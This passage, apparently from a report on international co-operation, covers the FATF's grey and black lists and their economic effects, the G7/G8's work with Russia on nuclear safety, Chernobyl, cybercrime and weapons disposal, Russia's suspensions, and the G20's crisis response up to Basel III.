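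In 2000 the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories". The G7 governments then issued co-ordinated warnings to their own banks, according to *News Release 2001-062* (2001), a G7 statement published by Canada. By the end of 2001 the FATF had named 23 jurisdictions. It cleared the last of them in 2006. With the G20's backing in 2009, it moved to the present system, which separates governments that promise to improve from those that do not.

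| List, as of October 2026 | Who is on it | What the FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial ties; for North Korea, end relationships with its banks and close their branches |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Check transactions more closely, in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | 18 jurisdictions, among them Angola, Bolivia, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam | Take the findings into account when assessing risk |

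FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, explains that the FATF does not require extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries and tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. Governments still dread the grey list because they expect banks to do more than the FATF asks.

Suppose a clothing exporter in Laos sells shirts to a shop in Chicago. Its local bank probably has no branch in the United States, so it relies on a correspondent bank, a larger bank that holds an account for it and makes payments on its behalf. Once Laos is on the list, the correspondent's software may give the country a higher risk score. Staff ask for more documents, payments slow down and fees go up. If the small bank brings in little revenue, the correspondent may decide the account is not worth the checks or the risk of a large fine for missing a criminal.

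Regulators reinforce this caution. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). It did not have to order them to stop doing business with anyone.

### South Africa on the grey list

South Africa was already a member of the FATF when reviewers examined it. Their report, which FATF members adopted in June 2021, set out 67 actions. Parliament amended several laws in late 2022, but the FATF still put the country on the grey list in February 2023, with a 22-point plan.

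The Common Sense's *South Africa's Illicit Economy Could Push It Back* describes South Africa's main weaknesses. Criminals could hide who owned a company or trust, and the financial intelligence centre, the police and the prosecutors shared information badly. Parliament could fix the first problem largely by changing the law, but the second required several agencies to change how they worked and show that they had.

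When a government finishes its plan, reviewers visit to check that the reforms have taken hold. The FATF removed South Africa from the list on 24 October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, according to Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). This was 32 months after the listing and more than four years after the review.

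Monaco went through the same last steps more recently. It received a preliminary pass in June 2026, before the visit (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*), and was off the list by 30 October (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

The South African case also shows that a listing is a penalty, not just a neutral warning about risk. The European Union and Britain keep their own lists of high-risk countries, supposedly to protect their financial systems. They added South Africa only after the FATF had listed it, not when reviewers published its weaknesses in 2021, though the risk was much the same on both dates. Removal from the FATF list does not guarantee low crime either, and The Common Sense warns that South Africa's illicit economy could put it back on.

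### What a listing costs

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse made the best-known case that the lists work through markets. She argued that banks and investors treat a listing as information about risk and may withhold money, which gives governments a reason to change their laws. She found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others did. In a sample of 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of them listed by the FATF, she also linked listing to a fall of around 15–16% in money coming in through banks.

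The most quoted estimate of what grey-listing costs a country comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021). They examined 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, and could use 81 of them in the main analysis. Of those 81, 28 had been on the grey list. Capital might leave a grey-listed country for many other reasons, such as a rise in American interest rates, which they had to control for. Including combinations and variants, they had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

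Kida and Paetzold chose their control variables with lasso, a statistical technique that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that predicted capital inflows, and again to find those that predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of grey-listing while controlling for both sets, so that they would not attribute a loss of capital to the listing if something else had caused both.

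They estimate that inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. An economy that produces $100 billion a year, or about $25 billion a quarter, would receive roughly $1.9 billion less in a quarter around the listing. In the 2008 financial crisis, only a quarter of the emerging and developing economies in the IMF data had a larger quarterly fall.

The estimate is less reliable than its fame suggests. Grey-listing accounted for only about 0.7% of the observations, and the result depends on the number of quarters included around the announcement. The main result uses three quarters on each side. With only one on each side, the estimated fall shrinks to 4.8% of GDP. A wider window captures investors who react early or late, but it also captures the effects of other bad news.

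Lagarda and Verastegui used similar methods, with additional data on bank transactions and currency markets, and found a much smaller effect. They estimated that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or between about $330 million and $650 million for the same imaginary economy. They also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a sudden drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Investors had already known about the countries' weaknesses for some time, so the drop probably reflects the listing itself. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list, perhaps because banks that have closed an account are slow to reopen it.

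Other researchers have found weaker effects. Kida and Paetzold mention a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect on bank flows, and another, based on international bank messages, that found a 7–10% fall in the number of payments sent to listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, re-examined the statistical models that had seemed to confirm the market effect. In their later analysis, with a fuller record of listings, they found no significant link between listing and bank flows, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They pointed out that banks already use many other lists and can buy risk profiles of individual clients, which are far more informative than a country's FATF listing.

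The evidence as a whole suggests that listing causes moderate economic harm, concentrated in poorer countries that depend on foreign banks. Fear of being listed may push governments to comply as much as the harm itself does. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, notes that people have strategically used stories of economic harm to get governments to comply. Businesses and campaigners, for instance, could press their own government by warning of losses. A finance minister in a vulnerable country has good reason to act before economists agree on the size of the effect.

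### Whether the rules reduce crime

The studies of capital flows measure pressure on governments, not whether money laundering fell. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the rules more directly in the experiment behind their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 firms in over 180 countries, asking for help setting up a company. Under the FATF's standards, the firms should have asked for proof of the customer's identity.

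Nearly half the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms were no more likely to follow the international rules when an email mentioned them. Firms in tax havens, which the first blacklist had targeted, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. One explanation is that the havens had responded to years of threats of a kind that rich countries had not faced.

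An email exchange is only the first stage of a sale, and some firms might have asked for documents later. The experiment was also done before several countries tightened their rules on company ownership. Even so, the results suggest that laws on paper had not made anonymous companies difficult to get.

In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the New Zealand researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that banks and other firms spend over a hundred times more on compliance than governments recover from criminals. The first figure depends on a guess at how much criminal money exists. It also leaves out any crime that the rules deter, and the usefulness of bank records in catching people for other offences. But the guess would have to be many times too high for the recovery rate to be impressive.

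The FATF did very well on the first three of the four levels of result set out earlier, producing an agreed text, a lasting body and new laws in much of the world. Its effect on criminals is much less certain.

### A rich club's rules

Rich countries founded the FATF, but most of the countries on its lists are not rich. The FATF acknowledged in IFC Review's *A united front* that more than a third of the countries the UN classes as least developed have been on the grey list. *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that the standards suit cash economies badly and compete with food, health and basic security for the attention of poor governments. Poor countries may also have different main problems from the founders, such as illegal trade in gold or wildlife.

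A more pointed complaint is that the FATF has been lenient with the countries where much of the money ends up. Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* notes that the United States and Switzerland rank among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy, yet neither has been on an FATF list. The same is true of Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg and Japan.

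The FATF can reply that it has changed since 1989. It now has about 40 members, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa, and it has listed some of its own members, including South Africa. A Mexican official held the presidency until June 2026, and an Indian official became vice-president in July. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have taken part in meetings as guests. In June 2026 the chairs of the regional bodies began to meet the FATF's president in a new strategy group. The FATF also changed its listing criteria in June 2024 to give priority to higher-income countries, and it added Kuwait to the grey list in February 2026.

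These changes give outsiders more say than in 2000, when they could hardly influence either the rules or the list. But guests do not have the rights of members, and the new strategy group only advises. The complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer, because the company-formation experiment found some of the laxest firms in countries that the FATF has never listed, and no G7 country has ever been on either list.

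### Russia's suspension

Russia joined the FATF in 2003. On 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia. This was the first time it had suspended a member, according to Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023). Russia can no longer take part in its meetings but still has to apply the standards and pay its dues. It also remains a member of the Eurasian regional body.

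The FATF suspended Russia because of the war, saying that Russia's actions ran counter to the FATF's core principles on the security and integrity of the financial system. Russia's anti-money-laundering laws had done well in their last review, in 2019. A year after the suspension, the FATF (2024) pointed to more specific dangers, including ransomware and Russia's growing financial links with countries under countermeasures. It asked governments to stay vigilant but did not put Russia on a list.

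The suspension was still in force after the October 2026 meeting. *Bank of Russia prepares for FATF commission in 2028* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Prime, reports that Olga Polyakova, deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November that there had been 14 requests to list Russia, and that she blamed Ukraine for them. The FATF decides by consensus, so China or India, which trade heavily with Russia, could block a listing.

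Going further and listing Russia would hurt a government that is financing a war, but it would also make it easier for other countries to dismiss the FATF's lists as political. Russia is preparing for its next evaluation in 2028. Polyakova said the evaluation mattered for trade with "friendly" countries, whose banks also look at the FATF's findings.

### Why outsiders complied

Russia's preparations help to explain how the FATF spread its rules so widely without the power to compel anyone. Most countries need foreign banks, and a large share of international payments passes through banks in the FATF's member states. The G7 governments could use this chokepoint through their own regulators. The seven also dominated air travel, but using that position to enforce the hijacking declaration meant rewriting treaties and losing business for their airlines.

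The FATF's members impose its penalty by publishing a list, and most of the burden falls on banks and the listed country. A government can end the penalty by carrying out a known plan, so compliance is a sensible choice for one that wants access to foreign finance. Anyone copying the method for AI would need something that members control and outsiders value as much as that access.

Countries that have already lost most of their access to the international financial system respond much less to FATF pressure. Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016, although in September 2026 it reported some progress on freezing assets. The FATF said in October 2026 that North Korea, which has faced its countermeasures for years, had become better connected to the international financial system.

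## Nuclear safety, computer crime and weapons materials in the years with Russia, 1991 to 2014

The G7 brought Russia into the leaders' group in stages during the 1990s, made it a full member in 1998, five years before it joined the FATF, and suspended it in 2014. Between the early 1990s and 2014, the seven countries dealt with unsafe Soviet reactors, computer crime and the remains of the Soviet arsenal. Most of this work depended on Russia's co-operation, but much less of it required Russia to be a member.

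### How Russia got in

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, first wrote to the G7 in 1989 seeking entry, according to *Impressions of the Birmingham Summit* (Bayne, 1998). He met the G7 leaders in London in 1991, months before the Soviet Union broke up. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, joined their political discussions at Naples in 1994. "We will not seek full admission to G-7 until we deserve it," he said at the time, according to *Russia Hails Creation of New G-8* in The Moscow Times.

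The economic case for admitting Russia was weak. *Bill and Boris* (Goldgeier 2018), a study of the declassified conversations between Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton, reports that the US Treasury thought Russia would dilute the group because its economy was small and not yet a market economy. In April 1996 Clinton told Yeltsin that if Russia joined, Mexico, South Korea and Brazil would ask to join too. Yeltsin replied that Russia was a great power. He rejected the label "7 plus 1", but accepted that a full G8 was out of reach for the moment.

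A year later NATO was about to invite Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join, and Clinton wanted something to offer Yeltsin. The two met in Helsinki on 21 March 1997. Yeltsin asked for a promise, in private if necessary, that NATO would not take in former Soviet republics, and Clinton refused. Over lunch Clinton raised the G8, which he called a matter "of symbolic importance", according to the White House's *Working Lunch with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997).

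Clinton proposed that Yeltsin attend the Denver summit that June from its start, and that all eight leaders hold one press conference and leave together. Under his proposal, the seven might still hold a "low-key meeting" on finance. Japan had long opposed Russian membership, partly because of a territorial dispute, but its prime minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, had told Clinton that he now supported it.

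The Moscow Times' *Russia's Long Journey to the G8 Presidency* describes G8 membership as a reward for Russia's acquiescence to NATO expansion. The timing fits, though "compensation" may be a better word, since Yeltsin told Clinton in Helsinki that the expansion was still a mistake. Afterwards, Yeltsin told Russians that Clinton had promised them full membership at Denver, but the Jamestown Foundation pointed out that week that Clinton had spoken in public only of a substantially larger role.

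Russia became a full member at the Birmingham summit in May 1998. Even then, the other seven leaders met for two hours without Yeltsin, and their finance ministers kept their own group. Bayne, a former British diplomat, reported that during the preparations the Russians had tried to weaken economic commitments that the seven could accept, though he saw no effect on the final texts. Yeltsin promptly asked to host the 2000 summit, but Hashimoto refused because it was Japan's turn.

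The seven's clearest political benefit from including Russia came the following year, over Kosovo. NATO began bombing Serbia, which had close ties to Russia, in March 1999. In May the G8 foreign ministers agreed on principles for a settlement, and in June the UN Security Council attached them to the resolution that set the terms of the peace. The principles needed Russia's support because Russia could have vetoed the resolution.

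When Russian troops then occupied the airport at Pristina, Clinton warned Yeltsin that he was spoiling a planned celebration of Russia's part in the peace at the Cologne summit. Goldgeier counts Yeltsin's wish to be honored at Cologne among the key factors in settling the dispute, along with Russia's weakness and the two men's relationship. So Russia's membership gave the other members some influence, at least over a president who cared about it as much as Yeltsin did.

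### Reactors that nobody could afford to close

The nuclear safety programme began six years before Russia became a member. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Ukraine had spread radioactive contamination over Eastern Europe and Scandinavia, and after the Soviet collapse, governments with little money were responsible for many similar reactors. In the G7's *Economic Declaration, Working together for growth and safer world* (1992), issued in Munich, the leaders offered quick help with operating procedures, repairs and regulators. For the longer term, they wanted to replace the less safe plants with other energy sources and look into upgrading the newer ones.

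The leaders disagreed over how to pay. European governments wanted a large joint effort, while the United States, Canada and Japan preferred to deal directly with each country, according to a Reuters report in The Independent. They settled on a fund that would cover only what their national programmes did not. It was supposed to reach $700 million but started with $75 million, according to Time's *Money for Red Nukes*. Germany and France, the members most exposed to fallout from the east, provided all but $14 million of the initial sum.

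The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments founded to help the formerly communist countries, has managed the fund since 1993. By the end of 2023 the fund had received just over €440 million, according to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*, still well short of the original target. Russia was both a donor and a recipient.

Liability was another difficulty. A Western company that supplied a new safety system could face enormous claims if the reactor later had an accident. Suppliers were therefore reluctant to take on large projects unless the law made the plant's operator solely liable, according to a background paper from the Moscow Nuclear Safety and Security Summit (1996). Russia and Ukraine were still writing such laws. Some Western governments and the European Commission negotiated separate liability agreements so that the work they funded could go ahead.

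By 2000 the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed about $1.9 billion to nuclear safety, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2000), a General Accounting Office audit for the US Congress. Experts from 32 countries and organisations met in 1999 to assess the results and found stronger regulators and better-run plants, with the most progress in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia and the least in Russia.

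The donors also wanted to shut the most dangerous reactors, but they had largely failed. Of the 59 Soviet-designed reactors still running, 25 fell below Western standards and were not worth upgrading, including 14 of the Chernobyl type. Several experts told GAO that the aid had encouraged governments to keep such reactors going. The repairs reduced the short-term risk of an accident but made replacing the reactors seem less urgent. In May 1999, Russia's economy minister credited foreign assistance with helping to modernise plants that the donors wanted closed.

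The European Union had a stronger inducement than the G7 because Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria wanted to join. To do so, they had to accept closure dates for their oldest reactors in their accession treaties. Lithuania shut its two Chernobyl-type reactors, one at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009, and Slovakia closed two older reactors in 2006 and 2008, according to the European Commission (2011). The G7 had helped to establish which reactors should close. The Commission links the judgement that these plants were beyond economic repair to the G7's Munich programme.

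Russia had no such reason. Its regulator has since allowed a Chernobyl-type reactor near St Petersburg to run for 50 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Leningrad 4 given five-year life extension licence*. G8 membership made no obvious difference to this, and Russia did not need to be a member to take part in the talks. Russia and France had jointly chaired a summit on nuclear safety in Moscow in April 1996, two years before the Birmingham summit, according to the IAEA's *Moscow Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996).

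The Munich leaders had also called for a treaty, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. Its members report on their own reactors and review one another's reports, a process similar to the FATF's peer review but without a blacklist.

### Paying for the end of Chernobyl

The G7 at first left Chernobyl out of the programme, because Ukraine planned to close the plant by the end of 1993. The Ukrainian parliament reversed that decision, as the British energy minister John Battle later explained (Hansard, 1998). Three of the four reactors had survived the accident, and Ukraine was short of electricity.

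Ukraine and the G7 signed an agreement in Ottawa on 20 December 1995, under which Ukraine would close the plant by 2000. The G7's *Memorandum of Understanding between The Governments of The G-7 Countries* lists the money on offer:

| Purpose | Grants, $ million | Loans, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety and decommissioning | 349 | – |
| Energy investment | 102 | 1,809 |
| Reform of the electricity market | 43 | – |
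| Planning for the effects on workers and their families | 4 | – |

The negotiators divided the projects according to whether they would earn money. A new power station can repay a loan from the electricity it sells, but a closed one earns nothing, so grants had to pay for much of the decommissioning. The negotiators hoped to use loans to complete two newer reactors elsewhere in Ukraine, which the G7 was prepared to support in order to close the plant it feared most.

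The package was less generous than it looked, because donors had already agreed to all of it, according to Down To Earth's *Chernobyl impasse solved*, and some of the loans still depended on feasibility studies. The text kept 2000 as the target year, but the negotiators removed it from the title at Ukraine's insistence. They also added a looser promise to decommission the plant in the "shortest, practically achievable time". A source close to the talks said the wording was "deliberately ambiguous" so that both sides could claim victory.

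The Chernobyl agreement was as vague as the Versailles compromise of 1982, but it held, and Ukraine shut the last working reactor in December 2000. One difference was that both sides already wanted the plant closed. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, had announced in April 1995 that he would close it, and the two sides still disagreed only about money and timing. The signatories also had a list of projects and promised to meet at least once a year to deal with obstacles.

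The wreck of reactor 4, which stood under a hastily built concrete and steel shelter, also had to be made safe. At Denver in 1997 the G7 announced a second EBRD fund for this work. Other governments contributed at pledging conferences, and more than 6,000 people worked on a huge movable arch that now covers the ruin, according to World Nuclear News' *EBRD concludes Chernobyl Shelter Fund after almost 24 years*. Donors have given a total of about €2 billion to the bank's Chernobyl programmes since 1995, according to DevelopmentAid's *Donors approve €30M plan to repair Chornobyl's damaged shield*. The summits could start such a long project, but a bank was needed to keep collecting and spending the money after the leaders had left office.

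### A round-the-clock network for computer crime

The G7's work on computer crime began with a group of experts set up after the 1995 Halifax summit. At Lyon in 1996, the leaders endorsed the group's forty recommendations on organised crime (separate from the FATF's forty), and it became known as the Lyon Group. It then formed subgroups on particular subjects, including high-tech crime, according to an American account for the G8 Sea Island Summit (2004).

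Janet Reno, the US attorney general, hosted the first meeting of the eight countries' justice and interior ministers in Washington in December 1997. RFE/RL reported her warning that criminals could now attack computers thousands of miles away without crossing a border.

The ministers adopted ten principles and a ten-point action plan, published in the G8's *Meeting of Justice and Interior Ministers of The Eight* (1997). Some principles were general, such as denying criminals a safe haven. Others dealt with specific police problems. They called for governments to make it possible to preserve electronic data quickly, and to let investigators read public web pages without permission from the country where the server is located. Under the plan, each government was to name a contact available 24 hours a day.

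The contacts had to be available at night because digital evidence may not last long. An internet company may delete its connection records after a few days or weeks, while a formal request for evidence from another country can take months.

Suppose someone breaks into a bank's computers in Toronto through a rented server in Frankfurt. The Canadian police ask their national contact for help, and the contact calls the German one, who checks the request and has the hosting company keep its records. To get the records, Canadian prosecutors then send a formal request for legal assistance, and the German authorities decide whether to hand them over. If the records show that the intruder reached Frankfurt through a server in a third country, Germany can disclose enough for the Canadians to identify that country and call its contact.

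The first call preserves the evidence but does not speed up the formal request. Bayne noted in 1998 that police co-operation had gone further than co-operation between courts, so it was "easier to catch the criminals than to bring them to justice".

The network soon took in countries outside the G8 and had about 70 members by the mid-2010s. In 2001 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature. Countries that join must keep a contact point available at all hours. They must also be able to preserve data for at least 60 days at another member's request, which gives that member time to submit a formal request for it. According to its explanatory report, the convention drew on the G8 network.

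Governments tried out the contact network informally and then wrote it into a treaty. With hijacking, the G7 had instead added an informal penalty to an existing treaty, then found that the penalty conflicted with other treaties. The network was also cheap, and governments that joined kept control because their own officers decided how to respond to each call.

Russia took an active part at first. In October 1999 it hosted the ministers in Moscow, where they issued principles on access to data stored in other countries, according to a list from the G8 Sea Island Summit. One principle allowed investigators to copy data from a computer abroad if a person with authority over the data consented. When a very similar rule appeared in the Budapest Convention, Russia objected that it violated national sovereignty and refused to sign.

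G8 membership therefore did not secure Russia's lasting support for the rules. The network did not depend on membership either, since dozens of countries joined it without being invited to a summit. Police need a contact in Moscow who will answer a call and act on it, and Russia can provide or withhold one whether or not it belongs to the G8.

### The Okinawa Charter

The G8 had much broader ambitions for information technology at Okinawa in July 2000. In their Charter on the Global Information Society, the leaders promised to spread the benefits of the internet to poor countries and people who lacked access. They created the Digital Opportunity Task Force, or DOT Force, to recommend how to do this.

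The task force was unusually open for a G8 body, with companies, charities and developing countries sitting alongside the eight governments. Their participation gave it more legitimacy than the Lyon Group had. It reported in 2001, and the leaders at the Genoa summit adopted an action plan based on its work. It disbanded after the 2002 summit.

The DOT Force had no fund of its own, and the leaders did not assign each government a share of the cost. Some members sponsored projects on training or internet access, but they were not obliged to. The ministers in Washington had asked each government for one official who could be reached by telephone, and it was easy to see whether a country had supplied one. "Digital opportunity" was in many ways a worthier aim, but it was hard to tell what any particular government had agreed to do about it. Commercial mobile networks probably did far more than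 the DOT Force to connect poor countries over the following decade.

### Submarines and nerve gas

The G8 promised much more money in June 2002, at Kananaskis in Canada. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaders feared that terrorists would get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and Russia had large, badly protected stocks of them. The G8 (2002) pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, beginning with projects in Russia. The United States was to provide half.

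The leaders gave priority to destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines, disposing of fissile material, and finding civilian work for weapons scientists. Creditors could also cancel some of Russia's debt in return for spending on these projects.

Most of the guidelines dealt with practical obstacles. Russia was not to tax the aid and had to protect foreign governments and their contractors from legal claims. Donors could send representatives to the sites and audit the spending. Each project would have milestones, and donors could stop paying if the work missed them.

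These terms meant letting foreigners into some of Russia's most secret facilities. Digges (2002), who reported on the summit for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, wrote that Russia's promise of access made the deal possible. He wrote that Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had reached this understanding in private talks.

The partnership now has more than 30 members, which have delivered over $25 billion, according to the Mulroney Institute at a Canadian university. That total covers more than two decades and many countries besides Russia, so it does not prove that the G8 raised its pledged $20 billion by 2012. Some of the money would have gone to Russia even without the pledge, because the leaders counted spending on expanded versions of existing projects.

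By the mid-2010s Russia had dismantled almost all of its nearly 200 retired nuclear submarines, many of which had been rusting at their moorings with fuel still on board. Foreign donors paid for part of the work. In September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared, mostly at its own expense.

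Foreign inspectors could watch Russia destroy only the chemical weapons it had declared. In March 2018 someone used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain held Russia responsible and accused it of having kept a secret chemical weapons programme.

Of these projects, the Global Partnership is the one for which the case that Russia had to be a member is strongest. Putin could approve the plan at Kananaskis as one of the eight leaders who wrote it, which was easier to defend at home than accepting charity from seven foreign governments. The summit also brought in European, Canadian and Japanese money. But the United States had been paying to secure and destroy Soviet weapons since the early 1990s, when Russia was not yet a member, and Bush could have negotiated access to the sites in a bilateral meeting. Russia's membership probably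 made the deal larger and quicker, but some version was possible without it.

### Suspension over Crimea

Russia held the G8 presidency for the first time in 2006 and made energy security the main theme of the St Petersburg summit. Six months earlier, its state gas company had cut supplies to Ukraine in a dispute over prices. The other members attended the summit, although the cutoff made the choice of theme awkward for them.

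The G8 leaders were due to return to Russia in June 2014 for a summit in Sochi. Russia annexed Crimea that March, and on 24 March the other seven leaders met in the Netherlands during a conference on nuclear security. In *The Hague Declaration* (2014), they announced that they would skip the Sochi summit and meet in Brussels without Russia. They also said they would suspend their participation in the G8 "until Russia changes course".

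The Irish Times' *Russia suspended from G8 in show of unity* noted that the leaders had stopped short of permanent expulsion. The wording also avoided an argument about procedure, because nothing in the G8's practice allowed seven members to remove the eighth, though each of them could decline to attend. The seven had kept meeting on their own to discuss economic policy throughout Russia's membership. The Russians had disliked those separate meetings, which now made it much easier for the seven to carry on without them.

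The suspension did not change Russia's policy. Clinton had been able to use the Cologne summit to put pressure on Yeltsin in 1999, but Putin evidently valued Crimea more than taking part in the G8 summit planned for Sochi. After that, the G7 relied mainly on sanctions.

Much of the practical work continued after Russia was suspended from the G8. The Global Partnership carried on without Russia and put more of its effort into other regions. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons three years after the suspension, which suggests that it did so for its own reasons and to meet its treaty obligations, not to keep its seat in the G8.

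The donors are now funding repairs to the new shelter over reactor 4 at Chernobyl. A Russian attack on 14 February 2025 hit the shelter and disabled key systems meant to help it last 100 years. The EBRD estimated that emergency repairs could cost more than €100 million. In April 2026 it signed a €30 million grant with the Chornobyl NPP, the state enterprise that runs the site, to prepare the work. The money comes from an account that held about €70 million, including recent contributions from France, Britain and the EU.

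## The G20 and the financial crisis, from 2008

In 2008 the G8 included Russia but not China, which held close to $2 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in American government debt. China's absence became a serious gap after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Banks in the United States and Europe stopped lending to one another because they could not tell which would fail next, and companies as far away as Brazil and South Korea found it hard to get credit.

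On 10 October 2008 the G7 finance ministers promised to support any bank whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, and within days their governments were putting public money into banks. The G7 could handle this first emergency alone because most of the failing banks were based in its member countries. But a recovery depended partly on spending by emerging economies, which now accounted for most of the world's growth, and the governments with money to lend to the IMF included China and Saudi Arabia.

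President Nicolas Sarkozy of France pressed for a summit and would have accepted one with just the G8 and a few large emerging economies. President George W. Bush chose the G20, whose finance ministers had been meeting since 1999. Because the G20's membership was already set, he did not have to decide which emerging economies to leave out, although Spain and the Netherlands complained until they got seats as guests.

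### Washington, London and Pittsburgh

The leaders met three times in ten months. In Washington, on 14 and 15 November 2008, they adopted an action plan of 47 points, most of them on financial regulation, and promised not to raise new trade barriers for a year. In London, on 2 April 2009, they announced $1.1 trillion for the world economy and created the Financial Stability Board. In Pittsburgh that September, they set deadlines for new rules on bank capital and derivatives, and named the G20 the main forum for their economic co-operation, a role the G7 had played until then.

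The money announced at the London summit attracted the most attention. The G20 communiqué described it as an "additional $1.1 trillion programme of support", and the G20's *Declaration on Delivering Resources through the International Financial Institutions* (2009) lists its parts. Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* examined each part in *Numbers mask lack of specifics*, and the economics site VoxEU noted which loans governments had promised before the summit.

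| Part of the package | Announced | What the leaders had on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to the IMF | $500 billion | About $200 billion that Japan and the EU had already promised; expected loans from others |
| Special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF creates and governments can exchange for dollars or euros | $250 billion | New, but shared out by IMF quota, so that 44% went to the G7 countries |
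| Lending by development banks | $100 billion | Extra loans over three years, some brought forward and many financed by borrowing on the markets |
| Trade finance, the short-term credit that covers goods between shipment and payment | $250 billion | $3–4 billion in contributions; the rest was a target for the amount of trade financed |

Giles put the new commitments at less than $100 billion, most of them already under way. His figure is that low only because it leaves out the SDRs, which he accepted were new. Amandla's *G20's trillion dollar magic tricks* (2009) put the new or guaranteed resources at less than half the total, which seems a fairer estimate.

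Much of the missing IMF money arrived later. Inter Press Service reported that the United States was expected to lend $100 billion and China $40 billion. Congress approved the American share in June 2009, the IMF issued the SDRs in August, and by March 2011 its members had enlarged its standing credit lines by roughly $500 billion. The critics were right about the announcement, but the summit set a public target that governments largely met.

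The leaders also claimed a fiscal expansion that would "amount to $5 trillion" by the end of 2010, according to the G20 Research Group. The British Treasury explained the figure as the total rise in government borrowing across the G20 since 2008. That rise includes borrowing to cover tax revenue lost to the recession. The London summit added nothing to the total, so the headline of PBS News Hour's *G20 Pledges New IMF Aid, Passes on Stimulus Moves* (2009) was accurate.

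### From forum to board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up in 1999 after the Asian crisis. Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank, had advised G7 ministers that banking, insurance and securities regulators needed a place to share information, since risks could build up in the gaps between them. By 2008 the forum had members from the G7 countries, Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. In 2009 it admitted Spain and the eleven G20 countries that were not yet members, which brought the number of jurisdictions represented to 24.

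The Financial Stability Board (FSB) still has 24 member jurisdictions. According to the FSB (2026), its members also include international financial institutions and groups of regulators. It consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups, and these can comment on the rules but do not take part in the decisions. Its secretariat of a few dozen people works in Basel, Switzerland, at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

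FSB members promise to apply international financial standards and to let others review how they do so. The FSB runs peer reviews of single countries and of single subjects across its membership. In October 2026 it published a review of the public money that governments keep available to wind up failed banks. At Cannes in 2011, the G20 leaders endorsed a system that monitors bank capital, derivatives and bankers' pay more closely than other subjects, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*.

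None of this has the force of law. The FSB's charter says its decisions "shall not be binding", and each member decides when and how to apply what it has agreed to. The FSB also has nothing as feared as the FATF's grey list. A bad review embarrasses a finance ministry, but it does not make foreign banks close accounts. The countries most likely to ignore one are large, and other countries need their banks.

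### Basel III, from summit to law

The rules on bank capital are the best test of the G20's method, because one can follow them from a summit into national law. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders or can otherwise absorb losses. Before the crisis, many large banks had very little capital, so a modest number of bad loans could make them insolvent.

At Pittsburgh the leaders asked for stricter banking rules by the end of 2010. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drafted them. This group of central banks and regulators had written two earlier sets of standards and had just admitted the large emerging economies. Its members agreed on the main numbers in September 2010, the G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul in November, and the committee published the text of Basel III in December. Basel II, the previous standard, had taken about six years to negotiate.

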